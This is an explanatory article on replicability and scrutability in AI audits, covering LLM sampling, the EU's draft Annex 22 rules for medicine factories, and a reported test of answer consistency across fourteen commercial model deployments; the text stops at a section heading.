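# Replicability and scrutability in AI audits: whether a system repeats its answers and whether a human can explain them

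## What the two requirements mean and why auditors ask for them

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic, evidence-based check of whether the system or the organisation behind it meets a stated standard, such as a law, an ethical code or a technical benchmark. Auditors tend to look for two properties, replicability and scrutability. Replicability means that a system returns the same output when it receives the same input again. A bathroom scale is replicable if it shows the same weight when a person steps off and back on. Scrutability means that a human can find out, and correctly explain, how a system reaches its outputs. A supermarket receipt is scrutable because it lists the prices and discounts, so anyone who doubts the total can add them up. Most ordinary software can have both properties, but systems that learned their behaviour from data often lack one of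 them, and sometimes both.

### The audit and what makes it possible

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes an audit from auditability, which it defines as the records, access and design features that let somebody carry out the audit. An audit can go ahead with very little of this, and the paper gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret and released little beyond the questionnaire that feeds it. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica audited the program anyway, by comparing its scores with what the defendants went on to do. They found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias. Without the formula, the journalists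 could not trace how the program had arrived at any single score.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors of the most capable systems to have much more access, so they can verify a developer's safety and security claims with non-public material such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

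Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, and they want findings to lapse once the system has changed, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Both are harder to achieve if the system's answers are not replicable. Suppose a customer complains about an answer, and the auditor sends the same question and gets a different answer. A single rerun cannot show whether the company changed the model, the first answer was one of many the system could have given, or the customer misreported it.

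Scrutability matters because auditors cannot test every input. They might try several thousand, and the public will supply millions of others. Knowing how the system works gives auditors some basis for judging how it will handle untested inputs, much more than a list of passed tests does. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that regulators may need explanations of specific decisions before they can audit effectively, though he grants that in low-risk uses nobody may need to know how a prediction was made. The EU's AI Act treats explainability as a principle but, as Verma and colleagues point out, does not specify a technique for achieving it in an audit.

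### Five kinds of sameness

A company and its auditor can disagree about whether a system repeats itself and both be right, because "the same output" is ambiguous. For example, if a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests and the model receives the same customer message twice, the two runs can match in any of five ways, from the strictest to the loosest.

1. Identical bits. Every number that the computer produces matches, down to the last binary digit. An auditor who wants to know whether anything at all has changed in the model, the software or the arithmetic needs this kind.
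2. Identical text. The replies match character for character, although the numbers behind them may differ in some distant decimal place. This answers the question whether the auditor can regenerate the letter in the customer's file.
3. Identical decision. Both replies grant the refund, one of them more politely. Here the auditor wants to know whether a customer who asks twice gets the same treatment.
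4. Identical distribution of outputs. Single replies vary, but over many runs the share of refunds granted stays at, say, 70 per cent. The question is whether the approval and error rates that the company reported still hold, and it takes a sample of runs to answer it.
5. An equivalent model after retraining. The company trains a new model on the same data by the same method and gets about the same performance. This bears on whether the development process is under control or the approved model was a lucky run.

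A system whose output is identical bit for bit on every run also repeats its text, its decisions and the distribution of those decisions. The reverse isn't true, since a system can reach the same decision each time but word it differently. Retraining is a somewhat different case because it produces a second model, which may be just as accurate overall but refuse to pay a customer whom the old one would have paid.

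The gap between what a system writes and what it decides causes the most trouble in practice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that writes database queries. One run asks for customers whose status is "active", and another asks for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The wording barely changes, but the second query returns a different group of customers. A character-by-character comparison would understate that difference, and it would also count two refusals as different when they are worded differently but mean the same thing for the customer.

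Official documents differ on which kind to require. Draft Annex 22, a proposed European rule for medicine factories, requires identical outputs. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, a set of criteria for making AI auditable, describes reproducibility as similar model performance from the same dataset, which is the retraining kind. The research paper *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) also accepts an outcome that is "adequately similar" to the original. An auditor using such a standard has to decide how similar is adequate, and should do so before seeing the results.

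Researchers don't agree on what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites a review that collected 34 definitions and interpretations of "reproducibility" and related terms, and some researchers use "reproducibility" for what others call "replicability". The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" for a result that a different team obtains with the original authors' materials, and "replicability" for one that a different team obtains with its own materials. According to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), attempts to repeat studies of commercial language models fit neither definition, partly because the models change in the meantime. Sending a system the same input again is closest to "repeatability",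 which *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) lists as the original authors obtaining their results again with their own code and data.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model can answer the same message in different ways, in large part because of a single step that engineers included on purpose.

Training leaves a model with a very large set of numbers, its weights, and these ordinarily stay fixed while the model serves customers. (Some systems do go on learning. Verma and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016 that learned from the people who wrote to it and was posting racist messages within 24 hours.) The model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula then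 turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which a customer-support assistant has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action.

| Next action | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
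|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so programs usually skip the formula and take the highest-scoring token.

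At any other setting, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. With T = 1, the range for looking up the order is 0 to 0.637 and the range for escalation is 0.637 to 0.839, so the assistant escalates the case if the draw is 0.70. With T = 0.5, the range for looking up the order extends to 0.869, so the assistant looks up the order on the same draw. The program adds the chosen token to the text and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. These steps repeat until the reply is complete.

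The draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random although a starting number, the seed, fixes the entire sequence. Sampling can therefore be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs and an identical starting state always give an identical result. Hydari and Iqbal show this with two copies of one model that share the same weights, settings, seed and text so far. Both copies compute the same probabilities and draw the same number, so they pick the same token. Their texts still match and their generators have both advanced one step, so they also pick the same next token, and so on. This argument assumes that equal texts produce exactly equal scores. In a commercial service that assumption can fail, because tiny rounding differences may depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

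So an auditor who sees two different answers may be looking at deliberate randomness, unintended variation, or both. Systems draw tokens at random on purpose, because always taking the likeliest one can make prose repetitive. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw if everything else stays the same. Unintended variation arises when the provider updates the model, the rounding changes, a database gains an entry, or a web page fails to load. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent any of these. Hydari and Iqbal advise auditors and engineers to freeze or record such outside inputs, since otherwise the second run is a different experiment. They are most concerned about agents, systems that act through tools as well as writing text. In an agent, one unlucky token can turn a look-up into an escalation, after which the tools return different information and every later step starts from a different state.

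Some developers have set the temperature to zero, hoping to get identical answers. Anthropic warns in its *migration guide* for Claude models that this "never guaranteed identical outputs", and Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors reject any temperature other than the default. OpenAI had a similar restriction on GPT-5 mini, an older model. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer quotes an error message that allows only the default value of 1. An outside auditor cannot switch off sampling in such a model, so it makes little sense to demand identical text. It is better to test whether the decision or the distribution of answers stays the same.

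### What there is to explain

Scrutability is also ambiguous, since "how the system works" can refer to at least three things. Mittelstadt distinguishes between a system's design, its general functioning, and a particular output.

For the refund assistant, an explanation of the design covers who built it, what data they used, how they tested it and who answers for it. Most of that can come from documents and interviews, and a company could supply all of it without anyone understanding the model. An explanation of the general behaviour describes the logic the assistant uses to turn messages into decisions, for instance how much weight it gives to the age of a purchase. An explanation of one output tells a particular customer why the assistant refused a refund. It need not describe the whole model, and Mittelstadt allows that one critically influential feature may be enough, such as a purchase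 date one day past the limit. But it requires what he calls traceability, which means the system must record the relevant data when it makes the decision, because nobody can compute the explanation afterwards without that data.

A company can satisfy an auditor on one of these and have nothing to show for the others. A well-documented test procedure does little for the customer whose refund was refused, and the regulator learns nothing about the other hundred thousand refusals from a convincing explanation of one.

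Many methods for explaining a complex model build a simpler, readable model that imitates it, either everywhere or near a single case. Mittelstadt regards these imitations as tools from which someone may derive an explanation, and he warns that a local one is accurate only for the part of the original it imitates. The requirement that a human explain the system *correctly* is therefore a demanding part of the definition, because a clear and plausible explanation can describe the imitation rather than the system.

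### Neither property brings the other

A system can have either property without the other, and all four combinations exist.

| | A human can explain how the output came about | No human can adequately explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same output | A published table of postal charges | A frozen neural network, run without sampling under controlled conditions |
| Same input, varying output | A fair lottery | A large language model, sampled at its default temperature |

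The frozen network repeats its answers because nothing in the computation has changed, which is also why the two copies above agree. Its owner can print every weight and every multiplication, but the printout would not help a reader understand the network. Mittelstadt notes that a model can be a black box because its workings are secret, or because they are known but too complex for a person to follow. Auditors could not examine COMPAS because its workings were secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but it helps much less with a network that has millions of interacting features.

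The lottery's place in the table is more contentious. Everyone understands the drum and the numbered balls and can explain how the winner was chosen, but a lottery isn't interpretable under the definition some researchers use, which requires that a well-informed person could consistently predict a model's outputs. That test seems wrong for a process that is random by design, because the rules determine only the odds, and a person who knows the rules can predict those. The lottery's place also depends on what counts as the input. If a computer makes the draw and the organisers publish the seed and the list of entrants, anyone can run it again and get the same winners.

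Although the properties are independent, replicability makes scrutiny much easier. Suppose an auditor suspects that the refund assistant treats some postcodes worse than others, changes the postcode in one request and sees the decision change. If the assistant always gives the same decision on identical requests, the postcode made the difference. If its decision changes one time in five even when the request is identical, a single comparison proves little, and the auditor needs many runs with each postcode. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded or sampling-free runs for diagnosis for similar reasons, even for systems that will use sampling when deployed.

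An answer can be replicable or scrutable and still be wrong. As Hydari and Iqbal put it, "Determinism, however, is not the same thing as quality." An assistant that wrongly refuses every customer with an apostrophe in their surname may do so in exactly the same words each time. Scrutability at least helps people find and challenge errors, as when a shopper sees that a receipt lists one loaf of bread twice and asks for the money back.

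## A draft European rule for medicine factories that demands identical outputs

European medicines regulators have drafted a rule that would require both replicability and scrutability. Draft Annex 22 would add six pages on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which government inspectors use to judge medicine factories. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from Europe and elsewhere. The public could comment from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). EMA has since reopened the most disputed passage, which would bar language models from critical work.

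### What the draft covers

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to machine-learning models that factories use in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that are both static (their weights stay fixed during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). Models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

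The next paragraph, which begins "Following the above", applies the same ban to generative AI and large language models by name. A factory may still use a language model for non-critical work, such as writing the first draft of a training leaflet, if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is fit for its purpose.

Neither condition implies the other. Sampling can make a static model's answers vary, and a model that learns continuously might give the same answer twice within a minute but a different one a week later.

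### A vial camera under the draft

Suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug. A camera photographs every vial, a neural network scores each photograph for damage, and a mechanical arm pushes damaged vials off the line. A crack could let bacteria in, so this inspection is critical and the whole annex applies.

Before any testing, the factory describes what the camera will see, including the rare cases (clause 3.1), and divides it into subgroups, for instance by type and severity of defect (3.2). It also sets pass marks for measures such as sensitivity, the share of damaged vials that the system rejects, and specificity, the share of sound vials that it lets through. Under clause 4.3 the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 92 of every 100 cracked vials, the model must catch at least 92. The factory therefore needs to know how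 good its inspectors are. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, the consultant Drapeau (2026) doubts that most organisations have ever measured this.

Clauses 8.1 and 8.2 deal with scrutability. During testing, the system should record which features of each photograph contributed to its decision. The drafters suggest heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that counted most, or SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed. Someone then reviews these features before the factory approves the test results. When the network rejects a cracked vial, the heat map should highlight the crack. If it highlights a smudge on the conveyor belt instead, the network may have learned to associate cracked vials with dirty belts, and it could miss a crack on a clean belt. Accuracy figures would not reveal this fault if the test vials had travelled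 on the same dirty belt.

This provides limited scrutability. The reviewer learns roughly which part of the image influenced the network, but not why the network classified that patch of glass as a crack. Clause 8.1 also covers only the testing stage. If a hospital finds a cracked vial a year later, the clause will not have required the factory to keep a record of the features that led to that vial's acceptance.

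Clause 9 covers doubtful cases. The network might give one vial a confidence score of 0.97 for "damaged" and another only 0.55, because the mark on the second vial could be a crack or a reflection. Under the clause, the factory should log these scores during testing and set a threshold, and it should consider having the model return "undecided" when a score is very low. An inspector could then look at the vial. This works only if the scores match how often the network is right, so that about 97 in 100 vials scoring 0.97 are damaged, and the clause doesn't require factories to check this.

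Once the network has passed testing, clause 10.1 puts it under change control, along with the surrounding system and the process. The factory must document every change, decide whether to test again, and justify any decision not to. Changes to the physical objects used as input to the model also count, so the rule covers glass from a new supplier even if the software is unchanged. Clause 10.2 adds configuration control, including measures to detect unauthorised changes.

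Determinism helps the factory detect changes. The factory could keep a thousand reference photographs and run them through the network every Monday. If a deterministic network gives even one different answer, something has changed.

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover the case where the camera only flags suspect vials and an inspector makes the decision. If the factory tests the model less thoroughly because it relies on the inspector to catch mistakes, the description of the model's intended use should include the inspector's responsibility, and the factory should monitor the inspector's training and consistency as it would for any manual job. The factory should also keep records of the reviews, and in some cases someone may have to check every output.

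In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as accepting less testing of the model in exchange for more monitoring of the person. One of his clients used an AI tool to grade factory incidents by risk, and the quality team approved every grade, each of which looked reasonable. The client and Bhandari did not notice that one site's incidents were never graded above medium until they compared several months of results. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile" when grading reports from this site, which did packaging. Some of those incidents should have been graded high-risk.

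Clause 3.2 might have helped where replicability would not, because it lists geographical site as one way to divide the test data into subgroups.

### Does the ban on language models follow?

The words "Following the above" present the ban on language models as a consequence of the two conditions. As drafted, it isn't one.

Part of the trouble is the word "probabilistic", which the drafters use for models that might answer the same input differently. In ordinary usage the vial network is also probabilistic, because its output is a score between 0 and 1. It still meets the condition if it returns 0.97 for the same photograph every time. The drafters must have intended this, or clause 9 would make no sense. But the glossary defines "static" and not "deterministic", so a hurried reader could conclude that the annex bans the systems it was written for.

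The draft also doesn't specify what has to be identical. If the output is "accept" or "reject", a tiny rounding difference matters only for a vial whose score is right at the threshold. If the output includes every digit of the confidence score, the same difference could make a frozen network fail the requirement on ordinary hardware. An inspector would presumably care about the decision, but a manufacturer can't be sure of that from the text.

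A language model with fixed weights is static. An operator who runs it on its own machines can get the same text from the same prompt every time by switching off sampling and taking some care with the arithmetic. The draft excludes such a model even though it meets both conditions.

| System | Static? | Identical outputs for identical inputs? | Allowed in critical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vial network with frozen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it passes the other clauses |
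| Vial network that keeps learning on the line | No | Not reliably | No |
| Language model with sampling | Yes | No | No |
| Language model without sampling, on controlled hardware | Yes | Yes | No, because of the ban by name |

The drafters may have meant the sentence as shorthand. Many factories would rent a language model from a provider that controls the settings, and an inspector can enforce a ban that names language models without examining any servers. That is a sensible practical reason, but it depends on how companies sell language models and doesn't apply to a factory that runs its own.

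The word "inputs" causes a deeper problem, because the network's input is a photograph and no two photographs of a vial are quite the same. If a damaged vial goes past the camera twice, it will have turned a little and a bubble may have moved, so the network might accept it on one pass and reject it on the other. The network is still deterministic in the drafters' sense, which makes it easier to audit, but whether the vial reaches a patient depends partly on chance. Other clauses address this better, such as those that call for test data covering rare variations and for monitoring changes in the lighting (10.3).

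### Risk or repeatability

Many in the industry want regulators to judge a model by the harm it could do and how well the factory controls it. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked EMA to let manufacturers do critical work with models that keep learning, models with varying outputs and language models, if they can justify the use on scientific and risk grounds. It objected to sorting all applications into critical and non-critical because risk comes in degrees, and pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels by their impact on product quality.

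ISPE also complained that the drafters never define "direct impact", although the whole scope depends on it. The vial camera is an easy case, but a language model that summarises past incidents for the person who decides whether to release a batch is much less clear. ISPE fears that companies will treat too much as critical out of caution.

ISPE found clause 10.5, on human review, too prescriptive and preferred automated monitoring that calls in an expert when results cross a preset limit. On a fast filling line, this is more workable than having a person check every output. But it depends on someone thinking to monitor the right thing, which for Bhandari's client was the pattern of grades at each site. ISPE's list of better metrics includes the Brier score, which reflects how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens and would help fill the gap in clause 9.

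In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, a post on ISPE's blog, Klimas takes his main example from the inspection of sterile products. Human inspectors miss defects, and each person's performance varies from day to day. Factories have long dealt with this by using a method named after Knapp. They send a set of test containers through inspection repeatedly and calculate how often the inspectors reject each one. If they reject a vial with a hairline crack on seven passes out of ten, its rejection probability is 0.7. A machine may replace the inspectors if it does at least as well. Klimas wants to judge other AI systems with varying outputs in the same way, and asks why regulators should hold software to a standard that they don't apply to people.

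The comparison shows that GMP already has a way to measure variable performance and set limits on it, so variation alone is a weak reason for a ban. Suppose one system always repeats itself and misses 5 cracked vials in 100, while another varies a little but misses only 1. If human inspectors miss 6, the first system could pass under the draft and the second could not, although patients would be safer with the second. Today's inspection cameras wouldn't necessarily be banned, because a camera with a frozen network falls within the draft's scope. Klimas concedes that AI can fail more abruptly and systemically than people do, and he would accept that some uses, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch, may stay off limits.

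Drapeau makes a better case for strictness, and it hardly depends on determinism. He accepts that drug makers handle variation all the time, for example in potency tests that use living cells. His worry is that a language model makes four of the draft's other controls hard to apply:

- The factory must show that its test data played no part in training, but it usually can't inspect what a language model learned from.
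- It must record the features behind a decision. A language model that has to explain itself produces more text, which may not describe the computation that led to the answer.
- It should set a confidence threshold, but the probability of a token is not the probability that a statement is true. A fluent falsehood can score highly.
- It must control changes, but a provider can alter a hosted model on its own schedule, perhaps without the factory noticing.

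These problems are not equally serious. The last doesn't apply to a factory that downloads a model's weights and runs it in-house, because the factory can freeze that model just as it can freeze the vial network. The first is less serious than Drapeau suggests, because clause 6.1 lets a factory collect its test data after training has ended. Incident reports written in June can't have been in the training data of a model finished in May, although older reports that closely resemble them might have been. The problems with explanation and confidence are harder to avoid, and they would remain even if the model gave exactly the same answer every time. It might therefore be cleaner for the rule to stop banning language models by name and require them to meet clauses 8 and 9 like everything else, though many would probably fail.

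Drapeau also mentions a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent in April 2026 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. Identical outputs would have made no difference here either, because nobody had checked them properly.

### How EMA reopened the exclusion

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026) notes of a 4 February meeting with industry. Trade associations there asked for a more flexible approach, including possibly allowing language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they were listening and had no position yet.

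By May the drafters were openly considering a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that they had to decide whether to move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. They would instead start from a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and from what a factory can do to reduce the risk. Cuddy and O'Connell also discussed the many requests for a section on training data and bias. The draft has two sections on test data but none on training data, where the trouble at Bhandari's client began.

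EMA then held a workshop. Experts attended an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group met in a closed session on 1 July to review what it had heard. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the event page, lists the questions it put to the experts. Many concern guardrails, which are controls placed around a model to prevent, detect or contain bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably they catch fabricated data and whether they keep working after a model update. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. That last question leaves open some form of ban, based on the decision at stake instead of the type of model.

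EMA had invited academics and other regulators as well as industry. But *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (EMA, 2026) lists speakers from ISPE and two other industry associations for all six topics, so the prepared presentations came from industry, which had mostly asked for looser rules. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, but its event page doesn't have one yet.

In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) fits the later date because it schedules the inspectors to deliver a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's column. The ban on language models in critical work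 remains a proposal until the Commission publishes a final version.

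## Fourteen commercial deployments asked the same questions ten times

A company can check whether its system meets a demand for identical outputs, such as the one in draft Annex 22, by running a same-answer test, which means sending the same request several times and comparing the answers. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a large same-answer test from October 2026 that covered fourteen deployments. A deployment is a model accessed by one route, such as its maker's own interface or a cloud service. None of the deployments returned the same text every time for every request, and twelve changed their verdict on at least one request.

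Suzuki works for GFLOPS, a Tokyo company that sells software for the same job. The study also tested that software, which repeated its answers perfectly, but nobody outside the company has yet reproduced this result. The counts for the commercial models should be easier to check, because Suzuki promises to publish every prompt and response.

### Seventy requests about blood glucose meters

Makers of medical devices must show that each device meets official requirements, and experts read long technical files to judge whether it does. A language model could draft these judgments for the experts to check. Suzuki took public documents on blood glucose meters from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and asked the models whether the meters met requirements from FDA guidance. Each answer had to contain a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short explanation and supporting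 quotations from the documents.

The 70 prompts ranged from 12,000 to about 500,000 characters. Suzuki sent them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, five times on one day and five times on the next, for a total of 9,800 requests. The ten copies of a prompt sent to each deployment were byte-for-byte identical.

One requirement was that the manufacturer test at least two meters and take at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. For "Satisfied", it cited studies that had used ten meters. For "Not satisfied", it cited other studies in the same document, in which the testers had measured only twice per meter. An expert who received only one of these drafts would not have known about the other two verdicts.

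The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which at least one run differed from the others.

| Deployment | Label, day 1 | Cited passages, day 1 | Whole text, day 1 | Label, both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Agent Platform | 0 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 3 | 52 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Agent Platform | 1 | 3 | 61 | 2 |
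| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Amazon Bedrock | 10 | 28 | 70 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude API | 13 | 42 | 70 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Amazon Bedrock | 14 | 42 | 70 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Azure | 10 | 15 | 70 | 11 |
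| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI API | 14 | 20 | 70 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 | 27 |

Much of the variation in the whole text is harmless rewording. Changes in the cited passages matter more, because an expert checks those passages. In every deployment, the cited passages changed on at least as many prompts as the label did, even though Suzuki's lenient rule counts two overlapping quotations as the same passage. Claude Haiku 5.5, through the Claude API, kept its label in all five runs on 57 prompts, so a company that compared only the labels would have called all 57 stable, but it cited different passages on 30 of them.

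Label changes did not increase steadily with prompt length. When Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same prompt twice through the Claude API, its labels differed 11 per cent of the time on short prompts, 5 per cent on medium ones and 22 per cent on long ones. For GPT-6 Luna on Azure, the figures were 3, 19 and 6 per cent. Quotations followed a more regular pattern. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 through the Claude API quoted different text 14 per cent of the time on short prompts and about 44 per cent on the rest, perhaps because a short prompt held one document and offered fewer passages to quote. There were only ten long prompts, so the figures for them are rough.

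The usual remedies did little to stop labels from changing. Eight deployments rejected a temperature of zero and the four Google ones ignored it, so Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that ran at that setting. It still changed four labels through the Claude API, but none through Amazon Bedrock. Suzuki also reduced the models' reasoning, the text they generate before answering, in the eight deployments that allowed it. Label changes became more common in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through the OpenAI API, the number of prompts with label changes rose from 14 to 42.

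### What to hold fixed, and what counts as the same answer

A test of whether a system repeats its answers must keep the input fixed, but the input can change without anyone noticing. A program may insert the current time into every prompt, or a chat assistant may remember the previous attempt. The tester should start each run afresh, compare the requests byte for byte, and record the route, the settings and the model version named in the response. The record should also include any settings the provider rejected. Eight of these deployments rejected the temperature setting.

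Next, the tester has to decide what counts as the same answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, compared ten runs of multiple-choice questions by the full text and by the option chosen. On a task about joke versions of film and band names, GPT-4o, now an old model, chose the same option in all ten runs on 95.2 per cent of the questions, but its wording varied between runs on every question.

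The definition matters even if the answers are only labels, because a vendor could truthfully advertise different figures for the same results. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the risk of bias in published papers five times. All five ratings were identical for 632 of 1,019 assessments, or 62 per cent. When the ratings only had to point in the same direction, the figure rose to 90 per cent.

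Free text is harder to compare. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the embeddings are. This method tolerates rewording, but it may also score two letters as close when they differ only in the word "not", so a tester who cares about the decision in each letter should extract it and compare it separately.

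Testing whether a system repeats its answers requires comparing individual answers, not just average scores. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* studied how doctors might prepare to discuss costs with knee-replacement patients. A model classified the same 408 items three times. Its overall performance was similar each time because mistakes on some items offset improvements on others, but any two runs disagreed on 3 to 5 per cent of the items.

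### Two measures of agreement

Suppose a tester sends P prompts n times each, and m_i is the number of runs in which prompt i received its commonest answer. Two measures are in wide use:

Share of runs matching the commonest answer = (1/P) Σ_i (m_i / n)

Share of prompts on which all runs agree = (number of prompts with m_i = n) / P

On the one prompt where Claude Opus 5.5 gave three different labels, the most common was "Cannot determine", in three of five runs. This prompt adds 3/5 to the sum in the first measure and nothing to the count in the second. Suzuki also reports the probability that two runs give different labels. For this prompt it is 0.7, because five runs make ten pairs and only the three pairs among the "Cannot determine" answers match.

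Atil and colleagues use the second measure, which they call the "total agreement rate". *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports the opposite, an "inconsistency rate", which is the share of items on which the runs did not all agree. The counts in the table above are also of this kind.

The second measure becomes stricter with every run. If a system gives its most common answer 90 per cent of the time on every prompt, all the runs will agree on about 59 per cent of prompts in a five-run test and 35 per cent in a ten-run test. GPT-6 Luna on Azure changed its label on 18 prompts in five runs and on 27 in ten, although it was no more erratic on the second day. Two published figures are therefore directly comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

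The first measure has the opposite fault, because it overstates consistency when there are few runs. With one run it is always 100 per cent. A system that chooses between two answers with equal probability scores about 69 per cent on average over five runs.

### How many runs are enough

A single mismatch proves that a system varies. Matching answers prove much less, and how much depends on their number.

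Suppose a system gives a certain answer with probability q on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability of getting that answer in all n runs is q^n. For q = 0.55 and n = 5, this is 0.0503, so a system that gives some other answer 45 per cent of the time will still produce five matching runs about once in twenty attempts. Testers usually rule out a value of q only if it would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely, so five matching runs do not rule out q = 0.55.

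To find the number of runs needed to rule out anything below a chosen q, the tester sets q^n = 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln q

For q = 0.95 this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 runs.

| Matching runs, with no exceptions | Values of q ruled out at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.55 |
| 10 | below 0.74 |
| 20 | below 0.86 |
| 59 | below 0.95 |
| 299 | below 0.99 |

Few testers will pay to run every prompt 59 times. Suzuki paid about $100 to run the 70 prompts five times on GPT-6 Astra through the OpenAI API, so 59 runs would cost about $1,180. The same 59 runs would cost about $13 on GPT-6 Luna.

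Testing more prompts can partly make up for running each one only a few times. If a deployment changes its label on none of 70 prompts, the same formula, with prompts in place of runs, gives a limit of 4.2 per cent on the share of such prompts where a five-run test would probably detect a change. The true limit is somewhat higher here, because several of Suzuki's prompts concern the same requirement for the same device and so are not independent. The limit applies to the deployment as a whole and hardly helps with a particular prompt. A sensible plan is to run many prompts a few times each, then do 59 runs for each of the few where a changed answer would do most harm.

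### Why to test on different days

The formula assumes independent runs, but 59 requests sent in one afternoon may all reach the same servers running the same software. The results show only how the system behaved that afternoon.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, gave each prompt the same label in all five runs within a day, on both days and through both routes. But the label changed between the first day and the second for one prompt through one route and two prompts through the other. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if each label were decided by a fair coin toss, which would make this pattern as likely as chance allows, five of one label followed by five of the other would occur only once in 512 attempts. Something probably changed overnight, but the model's name stayed the same and Suzuki had no way to see what was different.

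A one-day test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock would have been even more misleading. Suzuki also sent the fourteen deployments 49 much shorter prompts, each containing six extracts from the documents. The Haiku deployment returned identical text in all five runs of each prompt on the first day, but on the second day two runs of the same prompt differed 24 per cent of the time.

### Ten runs of one data analysis

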